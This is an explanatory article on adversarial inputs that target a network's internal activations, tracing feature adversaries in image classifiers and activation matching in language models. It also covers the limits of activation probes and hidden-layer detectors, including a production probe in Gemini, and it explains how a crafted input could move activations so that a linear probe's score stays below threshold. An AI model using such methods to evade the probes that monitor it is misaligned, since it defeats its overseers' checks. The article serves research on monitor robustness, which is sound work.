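# Inputs crafted to produce chosen internal activations in neural networks, and the limits of defences that read activations

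## What activations are and what it means to target one

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. The network processes the input through these activations, so a developer who records them can sometimes detect a property of a request, such as harmful intent, that isn't apparent from its wording.

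Since 2015 researchers have also chosen activations first and then searched for an input that produces them. The early experiments used images, and most of the recent ones use language models, the networks behind chatbots. Over the same period developers have begun to rely on activation-level defences, which read, constrain or retrain activations instead of filtering text. Google runs one in Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. But a network can represent one idea by more than one pattern of activations, or encoding, and a defence built around some encodings may not work on the others.

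### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes the two operations that each layer performs. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their result to the vector already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector h at one token position changes from one layer to the next like this:

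h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention's output + perceptron's output

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is the activation there. Since layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a change to the activation at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

In the four base models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each activation vector holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. For a question of twenty tokens, even a small model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector produces nearly a million numbers (20 × 24 × 2,048).

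### Directions that stand for concepts

Any meaning these numbers have comes from training, not from a person assigning it. Much research nonetheless assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with furriness. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the network is representing the input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur.

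The idea draws heavily on a 2013 finding about word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gives something close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that such results depend heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

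The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. The weak version is well supported, but a result for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or other models. Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a linear classifier distinguished black stones from white with 62% to 75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

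The usual recipe for finding a direction is subtraction. A researcher runs the model on many texts that have a property and many that lack it, averages the activations for each group, and takes the difference between the two averages. Someone who adds this difference to the activations while the model runs is using it as a steering vector:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push.

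Such an edit can test whether a direction affects the model's output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the direction that best separates English from Chinese text at each layer of two small models. An activation's position along that direction is its language coordinate. Pushing one model's activations along the direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in its replies to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of the same size. A classifier alone could not have shown that the direction influences the output, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. In the same model, removing the Chinese-English component at early and middle layers didn't make replies to Chinese prompts any less Chinese, but removing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to about 18%.

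### One idea, several encodings

Three kinds of input can lead a model to act on a harmless idea such as "answer in German". A user can state the idea outright by adding "Respond in German" to an English question. Context can convey it without an instruction, for example when several earlier questions in the conversation have received German answers. Akar showed in several small models that a search program can also find a string of tokens that looks like nonsense to a person but has the same effect.

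Their activations will differ, at least trivially. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a mathematical result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations. The important question for a safeguard is whether the differences are small and haphazard or the model processes the idea differently. Three experiments bear on this question, though none of them is about German.

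In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, sometimes through a short instruction and sometimes through worked examples. For each format, they identified the twenty attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that contributed most to the right answer. The two formats had seven of these heads in common in one pair of models and four in another. The shared heads' activations grew more alike in later layers, so the processing of the two formats seems to converge to some degree. They still concluded that it would be difficult to monitor what task a model has inferred across all the ways of presenting it.

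Unreadable strings differ more sharply from ordinary language. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) measured how much prompts for the same factual question overlapped in the internal units they activated, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind, whether written by people or generated by machine, overlapped by 33 to 66, and prompts of different kinds by 13 to 26. The two models were small by current standards, and the overlap between kinds tended to be higher in the larger one. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) covered more models and paired each natural prompt with an unreadable one optimised to have a similar effect on the output. A simple classifier could distinguish the two prompts in a pair using a small subset of the activations. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance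 at distinguishing between two sets of natural prompts.

So the same request, as judged by the reply, can have measurably different encodings. Training examples that are all plainly worded will cover only some of these encodings. A detector trained on those examples may still work on the rest if they share the feature it relies on, but its designers have to measure whether it works on them.

A researcher who can edit activations can also make a model reply in German by adding a German direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's replies, compared this method with plain instructions on questions in 32 languages. Its score combines how often the reply is in the right language with how relevant it is. For German, in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the steering vector scored 95.4, the English instruction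 70.6 and the instruction "Antworte auf Deutsch" 56.6. For Tibetan, however, the steering vector scored only 8.5, while the instructions scored 33.5 and 38.2. Success with an edit is therefore weak evidence that an instruction with the same purpose will work, and vice versa.

### How a linear probe scores an activation

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, stores one weight for each number in the activation and one offset. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products (the dot product, written w · x) and adds the offset b:

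score = w · x + b

If the score is above a threshold, often zero, the probe flags the input.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training had produced the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the offset b = −1. An input with activation x = (1, 0.5, 2) scores 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe flags it. Another input, with activation (0.4, 0.8, 1), scores 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and passes.

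Shifting the first activation by (1, 2, 0) moves it to (2, 2.5, 2). The score is 4 − 2.5 + 1 − 1, so it stays at 1.5 even though the activation has moved a distance of about 2.2. This is because the shift is perpendicular to the weight vector. Tsatsos makes the general point that a linear probe measures only the component of an activation that lies along its weight vector. In a real model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that leaves 4,095 independent directions in which an activation can change without affecting the score. By contrast, a shift directly against the weight vector would bring the first activation down to the threshold after a distance of only about 0.65.

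A prompt has many token positions, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens before scoring. Other designs score every token and then take the average or maximum of the scores. The choice of rule affects which mistakes the probe makes.

### Two ways for a detector to fail

A detector's recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every input has perfect recall but also a false positive rate of 100%.

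False positives matter a lot because most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 90 of them and flag 9,999 harmless requests. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave an error rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

Their results also show a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. A linear probe that averaged its scores across all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts and flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. A probe trained the same way, but using the highest running average instead, missed fewer than 2% of those attacks and flagged nearly 14% of the ordinary prompts. More elaborate designs did better on the two errors combined, though none was best on every kind of input.

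Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are the hardest cases. Tsatsos trained probes on a collection of prompts that used the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process (stopping a program). On a separate collection, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded dangerous. Moving the threshold would not have solved this, because a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second.

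### What a crafted input can aim at

Someone searching for an input may want to change the network's output, produce a chosen internal state, or alter what a detector reads. Experiments with these three aims can look alike because any of them may produce a strange piece of text, but each aim has its own measure of success.

An input that targets the output is judged by the model's reply. The best-known search method for finding such inputs, greedy coordinate gradient, looks for a string that makes a chosen opening to the reply more probable, without constraining the activations. Akar used the same search but aimed for the activations that a steering vector would have produced. This is activation matching, which searches for an input x whose activations a(x) are as close as possible to a target t, usually measured by the squared distance ‖a(x) − t‖². Altering a detector's reading is a narrower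 goal. For a linear probe, the input only has to put a single number, w · a(x) + b, on the chosen side of the threshold.

An input can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. If it matched the target activations exactly, at every layer and token position, the output and the probe's score would match too. Real searches only come close, and Akar found that a close match could still fail to produce the intended behaviour. Distance is also a poor guide to the probe's score. In the three-number example, a move of 2.2 left the score unchanged, while a move of 0.65 in another direction would have brought it to the threshold. Evading the probe achieves little if the model no longer does what the original request asked, and a lower score does not show that it still does.

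Someone who controls only a network's input can produce only reachable states, which are the activations that result from some actual input, even though an activation can mathematically take any value. We can calculate from a probe's formula which activations it would not flag, but not whether any text produces them.

### Kinds of access

Much therefore depends on the person's access to the model. Someone who knows the weights, the fixed numbers that a model learned in training, can run a private copy, inspect every activation and calculate which changes to an input would bring the activations closer to a target. Knowing the weights helps with this search, but the finished input, if it works, can be entered through an ordinary text box without access to them.

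Write access is the ability to edit activations directly while the model runs. Steering vectors need it, ordinarily at every step of the reply, as Akar notes. A person with input-only access can choose the model's input but cannot edit its activations or weights.

A user of a hosted chatbot has input-only access, and does not control all of the input, because chat software adds formatting tokens around each message before the model processes it. The user sees the reply and perhaps a notice that the service has blocked the request, but normally no activations or probe score. With an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware has every kind of access to their own copy. A chatbot user could search for an input on an open-weight model and then try it on the chatbot, but the two models' activations differ, so whether the input keeps its effect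 has to be tested.

Mishra and colleagues argue that safety research often conflates these positions. Switching off a model's refusals with a steering vector shows what a person with write access can do, but it does not by itself show that any prompt could do the same. They want evaluations to report the two separately.

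## 2015 to 2016: images altered to carry another image's internal representation

Early research on adversarial images concentrated on labels. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify it, although a person would notice little or no difference. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). For a picture x, they searched for the smallest change r that would make a network f output a chosen wrong label l:

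minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every picture they tried, on several kinds of network. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". They described adversarial images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random changes to a picture would rarely hit.

A vast range of activations can lead to the same label, so the label is weak evidence of what happens inside the network. A network could label an altered picture of a car "dog" while its activations were unlike those for any real picture of a dog, or for any natural picture. A detector might then catch the image by its unusual activations.

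Earlier work had hinted that internal descriptions could be manipulated too. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites an earlier experiment on SIFT, a hand-designed method that describes a picture as a list of numbers. Small changes to the pixels could give any two pictures nearly identical SIFT descriptions.

### Aiming at a layer instead of a label

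In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues altered one photograph, the source, until a neural network's activations at a chosen layer resembled those for another photograph, the guide. For example, a photograph of a car could be altered to produce activations like those for a dog, while a person would still see only the car. They called the result a feature adversary, and an image altered only to produce a wrong label a label adversary.

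The search solves this problem:

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

I is the altered image, I_s the source and I_g the guide. The function φₖ gives an image's activations at layer k, which the paper calls the image's representation. The first expression is the squared distance between the activations of I and I_g, so the method is activation matching with the guide's activations as the target.

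The second expression is the largest change to any pixel's colour values. It must stay below δ, though the search may change every pixel. Sabour and colleagues mostly set δ to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range. Without this limit, the search could return the guide photograph itself, which has a distance of zero. The problem doesn't use the guide's label.

Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is 154,587 numbers per picture (three colour values for each of 227 × 227 pixels). The usual target was a late layer called FC7, which has 4,096 activations and feeds directly into the class scores.

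The method does not require the target activations to come from a photograph. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) soon described a similar search in which the target could be any specified set of activations. Such a target may be impossible for any image to produce. A guide photograph's activations are achievable because the photograph itself produces them, though it is uncertain whether an image that looks like the source can produce them too.

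### How close the altered images came

In a test on 100 random pairs of source and guide images, Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Sabour and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, and on two versions of AlexNet trained partly or wholly on pictures of scenes. These networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

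Caffenet computes its class scores from FC7, so a close match there makes the guide's label very likely. The distances between activations are therefore more informative than the label. Sabour and colleagues divided the distance between the altered image and the guide by the original distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, 0 means an exact match, and a ratio below 0.5 means the altered image's activations are closer to the guide's than to the source's. In a test of more than 20,000 pairs at FC7, the ratio fell below 0.8 in all but 0.1% of cases, even with δ at 5. The pairs used only 20 source photographs, so the test covered a much wider range of guides than of sources.

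In Caffenet, the average ratio at FC7 was 0.32 with δ = 5 and 0.12 with δ = 10. Layers near the input were harder to control. At the second convolutional layer, which responds to small patches of the picture, the average ratio was 0.66 with δ = 10 and still 0.45 with δ = 25, where changes to the image are easier to see.

Distances can mislead when activations are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, so Sabour and colleagues also compared neighbours. For each guide, they found the three images with the most similar activations, did the same for the altered image, and counted the images that appeared in both sets. The table shows the results for 100 pairs per network.

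| Network | All three neighbours the same | At least two the same |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

The search sometimes failed. With handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, Sabour and colleagues often had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. The search also often failed at FC7 in a Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. They suggested that fine-tuning had distorted the layer's general description of a picture, so distance in that layer was no longer a useful goal.

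### Activations that are not outliers

An activation can be close to a natural one and still be abnormal. Suppose the activations of natural photographs lie on a thin, curved sheet within the 4,096-dimensional space. A point slightly above the sheet would be near many natural activations, yet no natural photograph would produce it. Sabour and colleagues used two tests to check whether their altered images produced activations like this.

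For the first test, they fitted a bell-shaped probability distribution, centred on the guide, to the activations of 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. This captured the directions in which natural activations vary around the guide. They then calculated how probable the altered image's activations were under this distribution. For comparison, they did the same for the five neighbours they had left out and for ten more distant ones.

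The second test makes no assumption about a sheet. It uses the same 15 reference points, x₁ to x₁₅, and compares the directions to them from the guide g and from the point under test, z:

Ω(z, g) = the average, over all i, of the cosine of the angle between xᵢ − z and xᵢ − g

The score is 1 if the directions are the same, as when z is the guide itself. From a point far outside the natural region, all the reference points lie in roughly the same direction, so the score is lower.

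On both tests, at FC7 and at an earlier layer, the altered images' activations were similar to those of natural images around the guide. Sabour and colleagues concluded that they were inliers, meaning ordinary members of that neighbourhood. The results were much the same when Caffenet had not trained on the guide photograph, so they don't depend on the network having memorised it.

A defence that looks for abnormal activations cannot separate altered images from natural ones, whatever its threshold, if the altered images' activations look no more unusual. If an altered image's activations at one layer exactly matched the guide's, any detector that reads only that layer would give both images the same score.

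The matches in these experiments were not exact, and a classifier trained on many feature adversaries might detect the remaining difference. Sabour and colleagues left testing this to future work. They also found that the result depends on a thorough search. When they replaced the search with a single step, the same kind of probability distribution fitted the altered images less well.

Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from an altered image's activations at several layers. The early layers still gave something like the source, while the later ones gave something like the guide. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, measured this change in a 12-layer vision transformer, a newer kind of network. They altered 500 images to match a target's final representation. The activations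 stayed very similar to the source's in the first three layers, gradually diverged in the next six, and moved sharply towards the target's in the last three.

A natural photograph of a dog would not look like a car in the early layers, so a detector could check whether the layers are consistent with one another. Researchers built several detectors on hidden layers from 2017 on. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) describes one that followed an image through 16 stages of a face-recognition network and detected feature adversaries after training only on label adversaries. The inlier result therefore counts most against detectors that read only the layer the attacker targeted.

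### How label adversaries differ

To test whether the inlier result was specific to their method, Sabour and colleagues made label adversaries using Szegedy and colleagues' method and examined them in the same way. The activations of these images were not close to their nearest natural neighbours, and a probability distribution fitted around the nearest neighbour described them poorly. These images therefore had abnormal activations that a detector could look for.

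The two kinds of image also differ in which of the network's units they activate. In Caffenet many units output exactly zero for a given picture, so one can list the active ones for the source and for the altered image and compute the overlap (the units on both lists as a share of the units on either). The overlap with the source was as follows:

| Layer | Feature adversaries | Label adversaries |
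|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The total number of active units in the convolutional layers hardly changed. The feature adversaries must therefore have switched off many of the units that the source activates and switched on about as many others. A label adversary keeps much more of the source's activation pattern, since it only has to alter the activations enough to change the predicted label.

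### What happens on a different network

A feature adversary is made for one network. Sabour and colleagues ran the images made for each network through the others, which misclassified 54% of them on average. The other networks usually didn't give the images the guide's label, so the imitation of the guide mostly didn't transfer.

An attacker who altered an image using a different network from the target would therefore have a fair chance of causing some error, but much less chance of causing the one they chose. The transfer test recorded only labels, so the second network's activations may still have resembled the guide image's in some cases.

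Later work suggests that whether an attack transfers between two networks depends on how similar the networks are. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small artificial networks and controlled how the directions for different features were arranged. As the arrangements in two networks became more alike, the share of label attacks that transferred from one to the other rose from 5% to 98%.

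### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes too small to notice can move activations far because each activation sums many inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

Consider a layer with only two activations, each the sum of 100 separate inputs between 0 and 1:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

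a₂ = x₁₀₁ + x₁₀₂ + … + x₂₀₀

Suppose the source has activations (3, 5) and the guide has (4, 4). Adding 0.01 to each of the first hundred inputs raises a₁ by 1, and subtracting 0.01 from each of the second hundred lowers a₂ by 1. The altered source then has the guide's activations, although no input has changed by more than 1% of its range. With n inputs per activation, shifting an activation by 1 requires changing each input by only 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 inputs.

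Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If each of the first hundred inputs randomly went up or down by 0.01, a₁ would typically move by about 0.1 (0.01 × √100) instead of 1. This is why a small, calculated change to a picture can alter its activations more than a larger amount of random noise does.

In a real network each input has its own weight, which may be negative, so the most effective change raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the activation moves by ε × m × n. Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea to build a single-step attack. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate to 99.9% with changes that left the digits readable to people.

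The example leaves out several things that make activation matching harder. Its two activations share no inputs, whereas the 4,096 activations at FC7 all depend on the same picture. Suppose instead that a₁ is the sum of 100 inputs and a₂ is the sum of the first 99 of them. To raise a₁ by 1 and lower a₂ by 1, the shared inputs must fall by 1 in total and the hundredth input must rise by 2, which is 200 times the earlier change and more than the input's whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues made the related point that in classifiers with several labels, usually no single change aligns with the weights for every label.

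The example also has only one layer and no units that switch on and off, so the effect of a change is always proportional to its size. And it assumes that the inputs can change by tiny amounts, which is nearly true of pixels but not of text, where a search can only replace one token with another.

### Competing explanations

Sabour and colleagues tested whether the linear explanation accounts for feature adversaries. Around the source picture they replaced the network with a linear approximation:

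φₖ(I) ≈ φₖ(I_s) + J(I − I_s)

Here J is a table of how strongly each activation responds to a small change in each pixel. If the network were close to linear over the range of allowed changes, a search on this approximation should produce nearly the same altered images as a search on the real network. But the search on the approximation never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, while the search on the real network got to 50% or less, even at the second convolutional layer. The paper concludes that linearity might not explain feature adversaries.

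Other tests of linearity have given mixed results. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that label adversaries lie on different pieces from the originals, and that the path to them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. But Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) reported in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* that a linear approximation works well in CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a common space. They could match the representation of any image they chose with changes too small to notice. CLIP is much larger than Caffenet and has a different design, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

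To test whether feature adversaries come from a network's training or its architecture, Sabour and colleagues also ran the search on Caffenet with random weights. With δ at 10, the average ratio at FC7 was 0.12 for one type of random weights, the same as for the trained network, and 0.26 for another. An untrained network can thus be about as easy to manipulate as a trained one, which suggests that the architecture is at least partly responsible.

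Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a broad class of convolutional networks with random weights, a tiny change to the input is very likely to be enough to flip a two-way classification. For a typical input of d numbers, the size of the change relative to the input is about 1/√d times a constant. Caffenet's inputs have 154,587 numbers, so 1/√d is about 0.25%. This result is about labels, and flipping one only requires moving one output past zero, whereas a feature adversary has to bring thousands of activations close to chosen values.

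Training can remove much of the weakness, so architecture alone does not explain it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 network in the ordinary way and another adversarially, on images altered to cause as much error as possible. They then used the same kind of activation matching as Sabour and colleagues. In the ordinary network, they could consistently get close to the target's activations while staying close to the source picture. In the adversarially trained network, they could get close to the target's activations only with changes much larger than those used in its training. When they removed the limit on changes, the search produced pictures that also looked like the target to a person.

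For images, one defence is a form of training that makes it harder to separate what a person sees from what the network represents, but Engstrom and colleagues note that it slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), argues that adversarial examples come from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, but then the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because a natural input activates only a few features at once. An attacker can combine many features in ways that natural inputs never do, so that the small effects add up. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best possible attack on their small networks from the features'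 directions alone, and the attacks that a standard search found pointed almost the same way (a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 means the same direction). They describe superposition as sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary.

The idea may also help explain the effect of adversarial training. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that the features a network drops during this training have more interference on average than those it keeps. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. Stevinson and colleagues tested attacks that change a label, so their results don't show that interference also explains how one image can take on nearly all of another's activations at a layer.

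## 2017 to 2021: detectors that read hidden layers, and how they were tested

By 2017 attempts to make networks classify adversarial images correctly had mostly failed, so several research groups tried to detect the images and reject them instead. Some of their detectors were early examples of defences that read activations from a network's hidden layers.

### A small network that reads a larger one

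Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to an intermediate layer of an image classifier. The small network takes that layer's activations as input and outputs the probability that someone has altered the image. It is a probe, but it has several layers instead of a single weighted sum.

They first trained the classifier in the ordinary way and froze its weights. They then used a known attack to make an altered version of every training image, and trained the detector to tell the altered images from the originals.

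Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Half of the test images were originals and half were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that cut it below 10%, although people could not see the alterations. On ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it scored at least 85% except in one case, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on larger changes from the same attack scored 78% in that case, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first detector had not learned to use.

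The detectors also caught some attacks they had not been trained on, mainly ones similar to or weaker than those used in training. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, noted that the best layer to read depended on the attack and that no single detector worked against all attacks.

Unlike most of their contemporaries, Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector's weights and tried to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The accuracy of a detector trained without this attacker fell almost to chance. When they trained a detector against the attacker from the start, its accuracy stayed above 70%. That is still low for practical use, since a detector with 70% accuracy on an even mix of altered and ordinary images could miss 30% of the altered ones and flag 30% of the ordinary ones.

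*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes two other detectors that read hidden layers. SafetyNet looked for unusual patterns of active units in the late layers. The second detector used statistics from the convolutional layers and caught more than 85% of altered images in its original test.

### Ten detectors, tested again

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, including Metzen's. They considered attackers who did not know a detector existed, attackers who knew how it worked but not its weights, and attackers who knew everything about it.

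Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. None withstood an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the image, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

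Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen's detector caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Attackers who knew about the detector had to change an image 34% more than without it, but the changes were still invisible. The hardened version of the detector might have done better, because Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy on a fixed set of altered images, as Metzen and colleagues did for their ordinary version.

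Another detector estimated how typical an image's activations at the last hidden layer were for the label the network gave it, and flagged atypical images. On CIFAR-10, altered images scored as more typical than their originals 80% of the time. Sabour and colleagues had found abnormal activations in images altered only to change the label, but they used an older attack, so the abnormality may be specific to that attack.

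Carlini and Wagner gave several reasons why the original tests were misleading. Many relied on weak attacks, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method. Most did not include an attacker trying to evade the detector. Some reported only accuracy, which hides the false positive rate, so Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report in future at least the recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

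Some tests also used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which risked mistaking a quirk of that dataset for a general statistical difference between natural and altered images. The difference one detector found came from the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero and which the attacks had made slightly positive. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

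*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of detectors against attacks designed for those combinations, and found them little stronger than the individual detectors.

### Adaptive attacks

The re-tests helped to establish the standard of testing defences with adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set out explicitly. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and must stay within the limits under which the defence is claimed to work, such as a maximum change to each pixel. If the designers later modify the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

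This matters because a claim of robustness covers every altered image within the limits, while a test covers only the images that a particular attack happens to find. The result of a test is therefore only an upper bound:

accuracy against the best possible attack ≤ accuracy against the attacks tested

An attack that predates a defence was not designed to exploit its weak points, so the defence may do much better against that attack than against one designed to evade it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that for any attack, someone could build a non-robust defence that stops it, so high scores against a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence of robustness. For example, *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a successor to Metzen's design that reads every intermediate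 layer. Its detection accuracy averaged about 93% on one dataset and 91% on another, but those averages cover four well-known attacks, none designed to evade it.

When a defence is tested against several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks works on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the images. Each test alone suggests that the defence works 50% of the time, but if the attacks succeed on different halves, an attacker who can try both will always succeed.

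A defence that withstands an adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. Only a mathematical guarantee could rule that out, and few defences have one.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each input number would change the output. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial images. It might include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or add randomness that changes the gradient each time. Very long computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. The usual attacks then fail, and the network appears robust.

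Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially. One defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and the team's attack reduced this to zero.

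The other two used adversarial training, and their designers' claims held up. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Most of the nine defences modified the input or the network instead of reading activations, but the same problem can affect a detector if its score has no useful gradient.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. For instance, an attacker who knows nothing about the weights should not do better than one who knows them all. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because they could replace it with a different picture. If a test contradicts either expectation, the attack was probably faulty. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs.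 Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022) argued that the list is not a conclusive test.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they attacked thirteen defences based on a range of ideas, all from leading conferences. They got past all thirteen, in most cases removing all of the added protection. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

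Nearly all of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but many reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new defence. Other attacks had so many competing goals that the search worked poorly, or optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

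Even a careful test could overstate a defence's strength. One of the thirteen defences used adversarially trained detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right. At a false positive rate of 5%, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. The defence was therefore weaker than reported, though the second version kept some of its protection.

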